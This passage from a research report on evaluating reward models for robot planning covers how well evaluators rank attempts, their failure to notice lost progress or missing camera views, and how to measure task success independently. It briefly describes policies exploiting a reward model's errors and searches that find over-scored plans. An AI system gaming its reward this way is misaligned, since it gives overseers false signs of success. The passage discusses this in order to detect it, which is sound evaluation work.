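The best evaluators ranked whole attempts fairly well. Among attempts at the same task, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its top score to the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. Full successes were about twice as common as usual among the tenth of attempts that Robometer or RoboReward scored highest.

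None of them reliably detected lost progress. Dropping an object was easier to detect than putting it down in the wrong place, which looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction. Correlation with time is a poor test because a clock, shown in the last row, gets a perfect result without using the video. As *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out, tests that use only smooth, successful demonstrations can't distinguish progress from elapsed time.

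When the camera didn't show the decisive part of the scene, accuracy fell for nearly every evaluator, and none could flag that the evidence was missing. A planner would receive an ordinary score for a lid that the camera didn't show clearly. Extra cameras helped most of the evaluators that could process several views.

These results are compatible with the weak ones from Yuan and colleagues' test. The videos show complete, real attempts that differ widely, while a planner has to compare predicted images of nearly identical movements. Good performance on finished recordings supports using a reward model to select training data or to check an attempt afterwards, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can choose the next push.

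Liang and colleagues argue that the harder a system optimises against a reward model, the more accurate the model needs to be. A score used to choose among a few recordings only has to rank them correctly, but a policy trained on the score can exploit its errors, as in *CriticHack*.

### Measuring success independently

A study of a planner should judge task success with a measure the planner didn't optimise. In simulation, this can be the true positions of the objects. On a real robot, it can be a sensor that the score doesn't use, or the judgement of a person who watches the outcome without knowing the score. A second reward model is a weaker check, because it may share the first model's errors if both learned from similar recordings.

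An evaluation should report the average score of the chosen plans alongside the success rate. If a larger search raises the average score but not the success rate, it is finding plans whose scores are too high.

Reporting how well a random choice from the same candidates performs separates the value of the score from the value of the proposals. Repeated runs give a realistic estimate of how well the best available choice performs, but they require at least one extra run per candidate. The number of ties and the rule for breaking them also matter, because a test reveals little about a score that ties most of the time.

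Small experiments can easily lead researchers to pick the wrong score as the best. Yuan and colleagues drew smaller samples from their own results, with ten attempts per task. The top score ranked first in only 10% of samples with four tasks and 13% of samples with all 24.

Running the tests with and without the score from the same starting states and random seeds removes some of the noise. In Gao and colleagues' test on the training tasks, the selector never changed the plan in 576 of 1,440 runs, and those runs had identical results in both conditions. On a physical robot, researchers can put the objects back by hand and repeat each candidate several times, but differences in placement will add noise.
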